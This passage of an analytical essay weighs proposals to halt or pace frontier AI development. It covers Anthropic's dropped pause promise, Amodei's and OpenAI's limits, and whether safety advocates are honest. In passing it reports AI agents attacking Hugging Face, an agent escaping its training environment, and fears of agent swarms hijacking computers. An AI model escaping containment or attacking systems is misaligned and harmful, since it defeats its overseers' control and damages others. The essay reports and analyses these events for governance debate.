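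### Amadori's three filters

MIRI's case depends mainly on alignment being hard. Amadori (2026), in *The Three Filters*, argues that the world needs international coordination to stop or slow development even if alignment turns out to be easy. Amadori works at ControlAI but writes in a personal capacity. The argument begins with an incentive. Superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else, so each competitor has reason to cut corners and to stop the others by any means. A plan for survival then has to get past three dangers, or filters:

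- War. A nuclear power that thinks it is about to lose the race will attack its rival's projects, and perhaps its power grid or government, before the rival can finish.
- Misaligned AI. Competitors will make their systems only as safe as they must be to be usable, and one of those systems will kill everyone.
- Permanent dictatorship. If somebody does manage to control a superintelligence, that person or small group can rule the world and prevent anyone from ever removing them.

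Amadori concludes that technical safety research, racing to build superintelligence first, and seeking influence inside companies and governments all fail the filters. The same filters can be applied to transparency laws, which are not on Amadori's list. One example would be a federal law that combined California's disclosure and incident reporting requirements with Illinois's yearly audits.

Such a law would do little to prevent war. It would bind American companies, but it would give China's government no proof that the United States was holding back. Published evidence of a large American lead might even alarm Beijing.

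The law would do better against misaligned AI. An incident report might reveal a dangerous flaw in time, and an auditor might catch a company ignoring its safety plan. But each company would still write its own plan while watching its rivals. Reports also work best for failures that have already happened on a small scale. Amadori is most worried about what happens when companies hand over AI research itself to AI systems, because the task will be new and nobody will have had time to observe the rare failures.

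Whistleblower protection might reduce the risk of dictatorship by helping an employee expose a chief executive who was trying to seize power. But Amadori expects a government to take over the leading project before that could happen, probably as a secret military programme. A disclosure law written for companies would then be of little use.

The law fails as a complete plan, though its supporters do not usually offer it as one. A ban in one country would fail too, because its rivals could continue. Even MIRI's agreement does not clearly pass the first filter, since it relies on the threat of military strikes. The filters are useful for finding what a plan leaves out, but not very useful for choosing between two incomplete plans. They also depend on the assumption that superintelligence brings an overwhelming advantage. Someone who expects several countries to stay roughly level has less reason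 to predict a pre-emptive war or a permanent dictator. Amadori answers that advantages in AI compound, so the gap will eventually become wide enough for one side to win.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Few people who want a halt have endorsed anything as detailed as MIRI's draft. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, along with an opinion poll, has the widest support. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

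The second condition goes beyond safety. Even if scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted one. Voters could oppose it because of jobs, religion, or a dislike of handing decisions to machines. The text does not specify who would judge either condition, how much agreement counts as broad, or how governments would enforce the ban. MIRI's researchers present their draft agreement as one way to fill in those details.

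The statement's brevity helped attract signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026, 71,390 people had signed. The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties as well as extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. They might also disagree about when to lift the ban.

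### The cost of stopping too much

A person can doubt MIRI's estimate of the danger and still favour a halt, if halting by mistake would do little harm. Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI scientists about the risks, makes this argument against colleagues who worry about overregulating AI in *Live disagreements with people around me*, a post of November 10, 2026. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation, because a delay in the benefits of AI is far less serious than the irreversible catastrophe that too little regulation could allow. Grace adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow development by accident, so the harm they do is also mostly delay.

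A rough calculation shows how much delay this asymmetry can justify. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75 percent of the people now alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. On the same assumption, removing a 10 percent risk entirely would justify a halt of about 13 years. The case for the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary would require a higher estimate of the risk, a more modest view of the benefits, or some concern for people not yet born. Many people would accept at least one of these, but on some reasonable views the harm from a very long halt is more than minuscule.

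The claim about badly designed rules is easier to dispute. Leicht warned about rules that push development abroad or out of public sight, and these would not simply slow AI down. Grace's argument gives a strong reason not to fear a halt that is longer or broader than necessary, but a much weaker reason to support one that stops only the most careful developers.

### Objections to a halt

Some critics say nobody could verify a worldwide halt. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines. Clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find, and smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips may be two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site until then. Scher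 and colleagues reply that a secret project would need many chips and a large staff, and would have to escape several kinds of detection at once. This is persuasive for training on today's scale but less so for research, since a few people with ordinary computers could look for a new way to build AI. Scher and colleagues concede that such small efforts would be harder to catch.

Another objection is that a halt would hand the lead to less careful states. MIRI agrees that this would happen if only one country stopped. An American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI therefore proposes a halt that covers every country. Only members could buy AI chips, and countries that refused to join would face sanctions and eventually force. The draft's own notes mention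 that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Threatening to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. MIRI's researchers also reply that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because whoever builds it loses control of it. That argument could persuade a government to stop voluntarily only if the government believed it, and the researchers acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough.

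Others fear that a halt would never end. Grace finds this baffling, and compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She predicts that if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will remember that and return to it when it is safe. But wanting to restart may not be enough under MIRI's draft, which requires the council to be unanimous before it can loosen the main restrictions. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place alone, and might do so if it was behind when the halt began. The rule is deliberate, and is meant to protect the agreement from short-term pressure.

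The last objection is about freedom. Reece (2026), a blogger who was unsure whether to agree, quoted an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery whose author found any national or global regime for regulating intelligence deeply off-putting and would rather take the risk, because "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose limiting it through narrow legal authority and transparency. They argue that continuing as now is far more dangerous to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Six months earlier, however, two of the same researchers had rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under both a halt and light-touch regulation.

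## The middle course of conditional pauses and agreed pacing

Some people think disclosure is too weak and an immediate halt would sacrifice too much. They would let companies keep building until a model proves dangerous, or have the leading companies slow down together. Most of the detailed proposals come from the AI companies, so it matters both whether the proposals would work and whether the companies would follow them.

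### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause needs a test, someone to judge the result, and a rule about what happens next. In a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people who work on AI risk, one participant proposed that evaluators list the steps a model needs to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. A developer would have to stop improving any model that could do 80 percent of those steps with 80 percent reliability, and could continue only after giving good evidence that the model would not cause the harm in question. The threshold is below complete success to leave room for error.

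The participant preferred a conditional pause to a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4. Safety researchers learn more from stronger models, so a later pause is more useful to them. By then the evidence of danger should also be clearer, and governments might be willing to accept a longer pause. Companies would not have to give up anything they already do, and most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, but the participant did not expect much gaming in the short run because the leading companies seemed to care at least a little about safety.

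Others in the debate worried about timing, because treaties take years to negotiate. A government that waits for a model to fail the test before it starts talking to other governments will probably be too late. Tests can also miss dangers, and the participant wanted evaluators to run them after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. The incidents of summer 2026 involved unreleased models, which showed that a model can be dangerous before its release.

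### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic turned the idea into company policy on September 19, 2023, with the first version of its responsible scaling policy. Anthropic (2023) called the policy a public commitment and aimed it at catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by capability and required stricter precautions at each higher level. If the company could build a more capable model but could not yet take the precautions for that model's level, it would have to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay deployment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

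Anthropic wrote the levels and the precautions itself, and no outsider could force it to stop. When it announced the policy in 2023, it had not yet set the precautions for level 4. It promised to set them before its models reached level 3, and warned that the precautions might depend on unsolved research problems. Nobody could therefore tell at the time how hard it would be to meet the condition for continuing.

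The promise lasted 29 months. It stayed in the policy through three revisions, up to version 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company had replaced an on-or-off trigger with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed increased competition and the lack of effective regulation.

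Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. Anthropic kept all of these in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Outside review improves on the first version's self-assessment, but a reviewer who finds a problem can no longer cite a promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless.

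According to GovAI, policies like Anthropic's were also a model for legislation, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But California did not adopt the conditional pause, so a safety plan can comply with SB 53 without one.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

A little over three months after dropping its promise, Anthropic returned to the subject with a different condition. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a paper about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They reported that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. In a test of speeding up the training code for a small AI system, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in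 April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude was still much weaker at choosing which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark worried that if models built their successors without people, the rare faults in today's models could compound until nobody controlled the systems.

Anthropic had not called for an industrywide pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was urging one. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. They said Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This is an expectation rather than a commitment, and it depends on what competitors do, whereas the 2023 promise depended on what Anthropic's own models could do and what precautions it had ready. The company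 firmly committed only to researching verification methods, helping build them, holding discussions with policymakers and other companies, and publishing the results.

Favaro and Clark argued that a company that paused alone would mostly change which developer was in the lead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Checking is harder than it is with missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo, computers have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark left all of this open.

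In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither the signatories nor their employers took on any obligation. Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with an early count by Andrew Trask. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Trask estimated that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

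The modest request brought together people who wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one.

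Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the signatories had given up too much for this breadth. He welcomed their admission that society might need to buy time, but complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was too soft but thought the softer wording was the right choice, because a blunter text would have had fewer signatures.

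### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei made more specific proposals. He had come to think that pacing was necessary because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act or deceive, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers so much that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The forum participant had similarly argued in 2023 that a later pause would be more useful.

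His plan has three steps, and he bound only Anthropic, and only to the first:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements of this kind may be illegal under current law.
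- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Embedded evaluators make it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise, but they cannot enforce it.

The November essay moved from coordination to legislation. Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The first three are moderate demands. For the speed limit, he suggested making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release,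 internal use or even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government could then order the conditional pause that Anthropic had once promised to impose on itself. Complying with the law would not protect a company from being sued for carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

An agency would now judge the risk instead of the company, but it would find the task no easier. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects its use to be contested, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which does not require anyone to decide how dangerous a particular model is. He also disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American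 lead over China, so a domestic law could not be enough. Pacing looks adequate if another year or two of research would nearly solve alignment, but much less so if a solution is decades away.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, is addressed to the other leading developers. Altman and Brockman proposed that the companies agree on "evolving limits" to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

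They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a score of 1. A limit would therefore be a score that no model may go below. This score is much easier to check than a claim about danger. But perplexity, like a limit on training operations, may miss some of the gains that developers make after a model's main training.

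Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is about right if the companies themselves decide when to loosen a limit, but too harsh if an independent body does.

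OpenAI had recently paused some work without any agreement. It said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

### What a six-week delay achieves

As a precaution, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that they needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required a similar delay, but this time the company acted without a published promise to do so.

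Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The two figures differ so much because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. During those weeks its staff and existing models could keep running smaller experiments and looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Dangerous capabilities depend on the whole body of research as well as on when one run starts. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, its own progress would have been delayed much more.

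For the same reason, a shorter wait can have a larger effect if it delays research and happens repeatedly. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, all of which are very uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep observing them as AI takes over its own development.

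| Measure | How often it applies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | Once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period | With each new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | With each new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all office work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

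These estimates cover only the time gained. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to align it better, and six weeks of work on those problems could make the model safer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work. But a single delayed run achieves very little for someone who wants the whole industry to have more time.

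### The option to pause

ControlAI soon objected to Anthropic's June paper and to a similar post that OpenAI published a few days later. It pointed out that neither company had called for a pause, despite what headlines suggested. It thought the companies were being deliberately vague, so that people worried about safety could hear a call to slow down while investors could hear that the companies were close to automating AI research. ControlAI noted that Clark had told CNN Anthropic would keep building, and advised readers to judge the companies by what they did and what they said without hedging.

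Some readers of ControlAI's criticism answered that an option to pause is worth asking for in its own right. They also noted that Clark had gone on to tell CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and might one day want a brake. Countries cannot verify a pause until someone has built the tools for it, so even people who want to stop tomorrow need those tools first. People who doubt a pause will ever be necessary can support building them as a precaution. Mowshowitz makes the same case for the July letter, and adds that if governments wait until the danger is obvious, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods. MIRI's researchers similarly distinguish building an off switch from using it.

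The reply is convincing about the order of work, but it assumes there is time to finish. Favaro and Clark note that earlier arms control systems took decades to build and that the world does not have decades now. A company can support research into verification for years while it trains stronger models, and nobody could say it had broken its word. The request would be harder to use as cover if it set a deadline for the tools and stated what would trigger their use.

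Other critics think such calls mainly serve the companies that make them. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, summed up Anthropic's June message as "you want the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and linked this to its upcoming share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and he does not think the industry should police itself.

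A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit whichever company was ahead, and Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It could still reduce the risk, because companies are unlikely to accept an agreement that would make them lose their position. Steps that set a company back while its rivals carry on, such as OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November, are better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's call for legislation is weaker evidence, since President Trump has shown no interest in pacing and a company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass soon. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept supporting the law once Congress was close to passing it.

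## Whether the demand must match the danger claimed

Many people who warn that AI could kill everyone ask governments for little more than published safety plans and a yearly audit. Some critics say these advocates dishonestly hide what they really want. Others say their position is incoherent because the remedy is far too small for the danger. Outsiders often suspect that the advocates do not believe their own warnings. These complaints need separate answers, since an honest person can still choose a useless remedy.

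### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of dishonesty in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour is the same writer who later described ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers. They had met many people who thought a halt would be best but infeasible, and who therefore argued in public for something weaker, such as responsible scaling policies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

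1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards human-level AI, and that carrying on brings a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies.
2. They do not say so publicly, and they promote weaker measures much more loudly.
3. Other people therefore come to believe that there is an acceptable way to carry on, and that most of the AI safety community opposes a halt.
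4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.
5. So these people are lying.

Leahy and Alfour also thought the silence was bad strategy. They argued that a halt sounds extreme partly because so few respected people call for one, and each of them keeps quiet because it sounds extreme. If the main safety organisations and the safety staff at AI companies all spoke up, each speaker would be worse off in the short term, but coordination would become much easier. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, a commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* similarly argued that a warning of extinction sounds much less strange from fifty people at well-known institutions than from Eliezer Yudkowsky alone.

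The essay gives no evidence of how many people held the belief in the first premise, and some who replied did not hold it. One thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5 percent if a regulator made them compulsory, partly by stopping development where necessary. Someone with that view can support such policies without hiding anything. Another reader worried that the essay's standard would lead people to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

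Leahy and Alfour's main named example was also a poor one. They wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organisation had helped develop responsible scaling policies. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and pointed to a post he had just published, in which he made clear both what he would prefer and what he was asking for. He wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly further if the world were united on the goal, but that governments seemed unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which might push development into countries with laxer rules. He added that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses.

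The fourth premise is too broad. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and does not usually mention it. People predictably assume he does not take them, but nobody would call him a liar. Keeping quiet deceives people only if they could reasonably expect to be told. An official who asks an AI expert for advice on AI risk can expect to hear what the expert thinks the main risk is, but a stranger at a party cannot.

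Alfour defended the broad definition in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, which defines a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that people can lie by accident, that lying is sometimes justified, and that an honest person can spread lies by repeating the convenient arguments of their group. These concessions make the definition more workable, but they weaken the original accusation. If someone can lie by accident, showing that they lied does not show that they were a coward or wanted power. The first essay had also called the behaviour "lying for personal gain". A commenter who agreed with most of it objected that people do not normally use that phrase for someone who seeks influence to help everyone, so the phrase was misleading by the essay's own standard.

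### Wanting $20 and asking for $15

The best-known reply to the essay, a comment in its Effective Altruism Forum discussion, compares AI policy to the minimum wage. Someone might want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The commenter said this is not remotely dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20 elsewhere. In the same way, a person can believe that an ideal society would stop AI development and still campaign for a reporting law.

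The comparison shows that asking for a second-best policy is not in itself a lie. But the defence fails if the campaigner claims that $15 is enough or denies wanting more when asked, and it becomes weak if the campaigner calls people who ask for $20 extremists. Leahy and Alfour made a similar complaint about ARC, Christiano's organisation, which described its scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The phrase does not mean that a moratorium would be wrong, but, as one Alignment Forum commenter argued, it suggests that aiming for one is not sensible, and ARC gave no argument for that.

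Legislators know roughly what a wage of $15 would buy, so they can judge for themselves how poor a worker earning it would be. But few can judge the danger from AI, and they may treat the size of the request as a clue to the size of the problem. An AI expert who asks for little therefore has more reason than a wage campaigner to say what they would ideally want.

One Alignment Forum commenter had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. The commenter thought many of them worried more about an AI takeover than about AI-designed biological weapons, but cited the weapons when arguing for regulation because it was easier to get officials to take them seriously. The commenter did not call this lying, since these advocates believed in both dangers and people in politics often leave things out. It would become a lie if an official asked directly about a takeover and the advocate's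 answer implied a lower risk than the advocate believed.

Another commenter replied that this had more or less happened. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", said the question was really difficult, and then recommended outside tests, audits and better tracking of computing power. The commenter was confident that this answer did not sum up Matheny's beliefs. A third person thought calling it a lie was a stretch. "I don't know" can be a truthful answer to a question about probability, although a rough range would have given the senator more information.

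In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation about these norms, one participant agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. After moving to Washington, she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

Experts may have a duty to give the public an honest estimate of the danger without having a duty to support the most drastic remedy. One Alignment Forum commenter wanted experts to be open about catastrophic risk but did not want them pressured to endorse a pause, which the commenter considered bad policy. In the commenter's view, climate scientists helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was dangerous, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it, even though halving consumption overnight would probably solve the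 problem.

### Sam Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 is a useful test because a senator asked him directly what he feared. One person who replied to Leahy and Alfour's essay called Altman's answer a lie of omission. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, gives the full exchange.

Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was his own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was and whether he shared that concern. Altman talked only about jobs. He expected AI to affect them significantly but was optimistic about the new ones it would create, and he described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

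Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not answered. "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment", he told the senators. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman did not mention extinction. He said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

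Altman had been more explicit in an interview earlier that year, when he called human extinction the worst case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs*. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, as Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

Altman was clearly evasive. He had two chances to correct Blumenthal's suggestion about jobs, and his second answer was much vaguer than what he said before and after the hearing. He does not seem to have said anything false about his fears, so he did not lie in the ordinary sense. By Alfour's definition he probably did, because a listener could easily have concluded that he had no particular catastrophe in mind. But the senators had just heard his old statement about the end of humanity, which makes it harder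 to say that he concealed it from them.

Altman's other answers make him look more candid. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that somebody might use AI "to kill all of us" and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent audits. He said unprompted near the end, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, that the hearing had mostly covered current risks and that Congress should also discuss how to confront more capable systems, which were perhaps not very far off. He rejected a six-month pause. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

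In his testimony, Altman understated the danger but asked for licensing, which is the most restrictive of the moderate demands and goes well beyond what California, New York or Illinois later enacted. The size of a demand is therefore a poor guide to the speaker's honesty, although Leahy and Alfour assumed that people hide their beliefs to make a small demand look reasonable.

### Why a small demand can make sense

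Advocates can choose between policies by comparing what a campaign for each would achieve. A campaign's expected benefit is the reduction in risk if the policy passes, multiplied by how much the campaign raises the chance of it passing. An honest advocate who says AI threatens everyone's life can therefore have good reason to campaign for annual reports, even though the demand may seem inconsistent with the danger.

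The numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that the two campaigns cost the same.

| | Campaign for a halt | Campaign for a reporting law |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk if the policy passes | 8 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| Increase in its chance of passing because of the campaign | 1 percentage point | 40 percentage points |
| Expected cut in risk | 0.08 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |

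If passed, the halt would do almost 27 times as much good as the reporting law, but the campaign for the reporting law is 40 times as effective at getting its policy passed. Someone who believed these numbers could be terrified of AI and still sensibly work on the reporting law.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the campaign for a halt raised the chance of one by 2 percentage points rather than 1, its expected benefit would be 0.16 points and it would be the better choice. If it raised the chance by 1.5 points, the two campaigns would be equal. Nobody can tell whether a campaign would raise the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point or by 2, so two people who agree completely about the danger can reasonably choose different campaigns. The result depends just as much on the estimate for the reporting law. If the law cut the risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.3, the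 two campaigns would again be equal. If it did nothing, as some supporters of a halt believe, it would not be worth campaigning for, however likely it was to pass.

A greater danger favours the halt only if it increases the halt's effect proportionally more than the reporting law's. If both policies cut the risk by twice as much, campaigning for the law would still give the larger expected reduction. But suppose the halt removed 64 points of risk and the law still removed 0.3. Campaigning for the halt would then give the larger expected reduction, 0.64 points against 0.12. Supporters of a halt who think alignment is nearly impossible have something like this in mind.

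Two readers of Leahy and Alfour's essay disagreed about this question. One thought AI safety was unlike other movements because it asks people to save their own lives rather than help someone else. The other, an expert in animal advocacy, answered that higher stakes do not directly change which strategy works best. This reader thought an uncompromising demand suits a cause that already has very wide agreement, and that AI safety had much less agreement than the climate movement. Self-interest could still help create wide agreement, which would raise the chance of a halt.

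The example leaves out several things, most importantly how each campaign affects the other. If the campaign for a halt also made the reporting law 15 percentage points more likely to pass, its total benefit would rise from 0.08 to 0.125 points, slightly more than the reporting campaign's. If it made the law 15 points less likely, the total would fall to 0.035. A reporting law could also make a later halt easier or harder to win. Other omissions are the drawbacks of a halt, the time each policy would take to pass, and the chance that a failed campaign for a halt would lead to a weaker pause. The choice in the example is also all or nothing, but a movement can fund both campaigns, and the tenth lobbyist for a reporting law probably adds less than the first.

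Some people who make small demands hold incoherent positions. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, calls that risk intolerable, and then says a reporting law is sufficient needs to explain how the law would remove most of the risk. Without that explanation, they can defend the law as the best use of a campaign's money, but not as enough. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws avoided this mistake by calling for coordinated pacing and more legislation.

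### Whether listeners doubt the warning

Someone who sincerely expects extinction could still choose the reporting law over a halt, for the reasons above. An outsider therefore can't deduce from a modest demand that the person making it doesn't expect extinction, but the demand can be weak evidence of insincerity. In another invented example, 60 percent of people who sincerely fear extinction ask only for modest rules, and 90 percent of people who pretend to fear it do the same. A listener who initially put the chance that a speaker was pretending at 50 percent should raise it to 60 percent after hearing a modest demand. If both groups asked for modest rules equally often, the demand would not be evidence either way.

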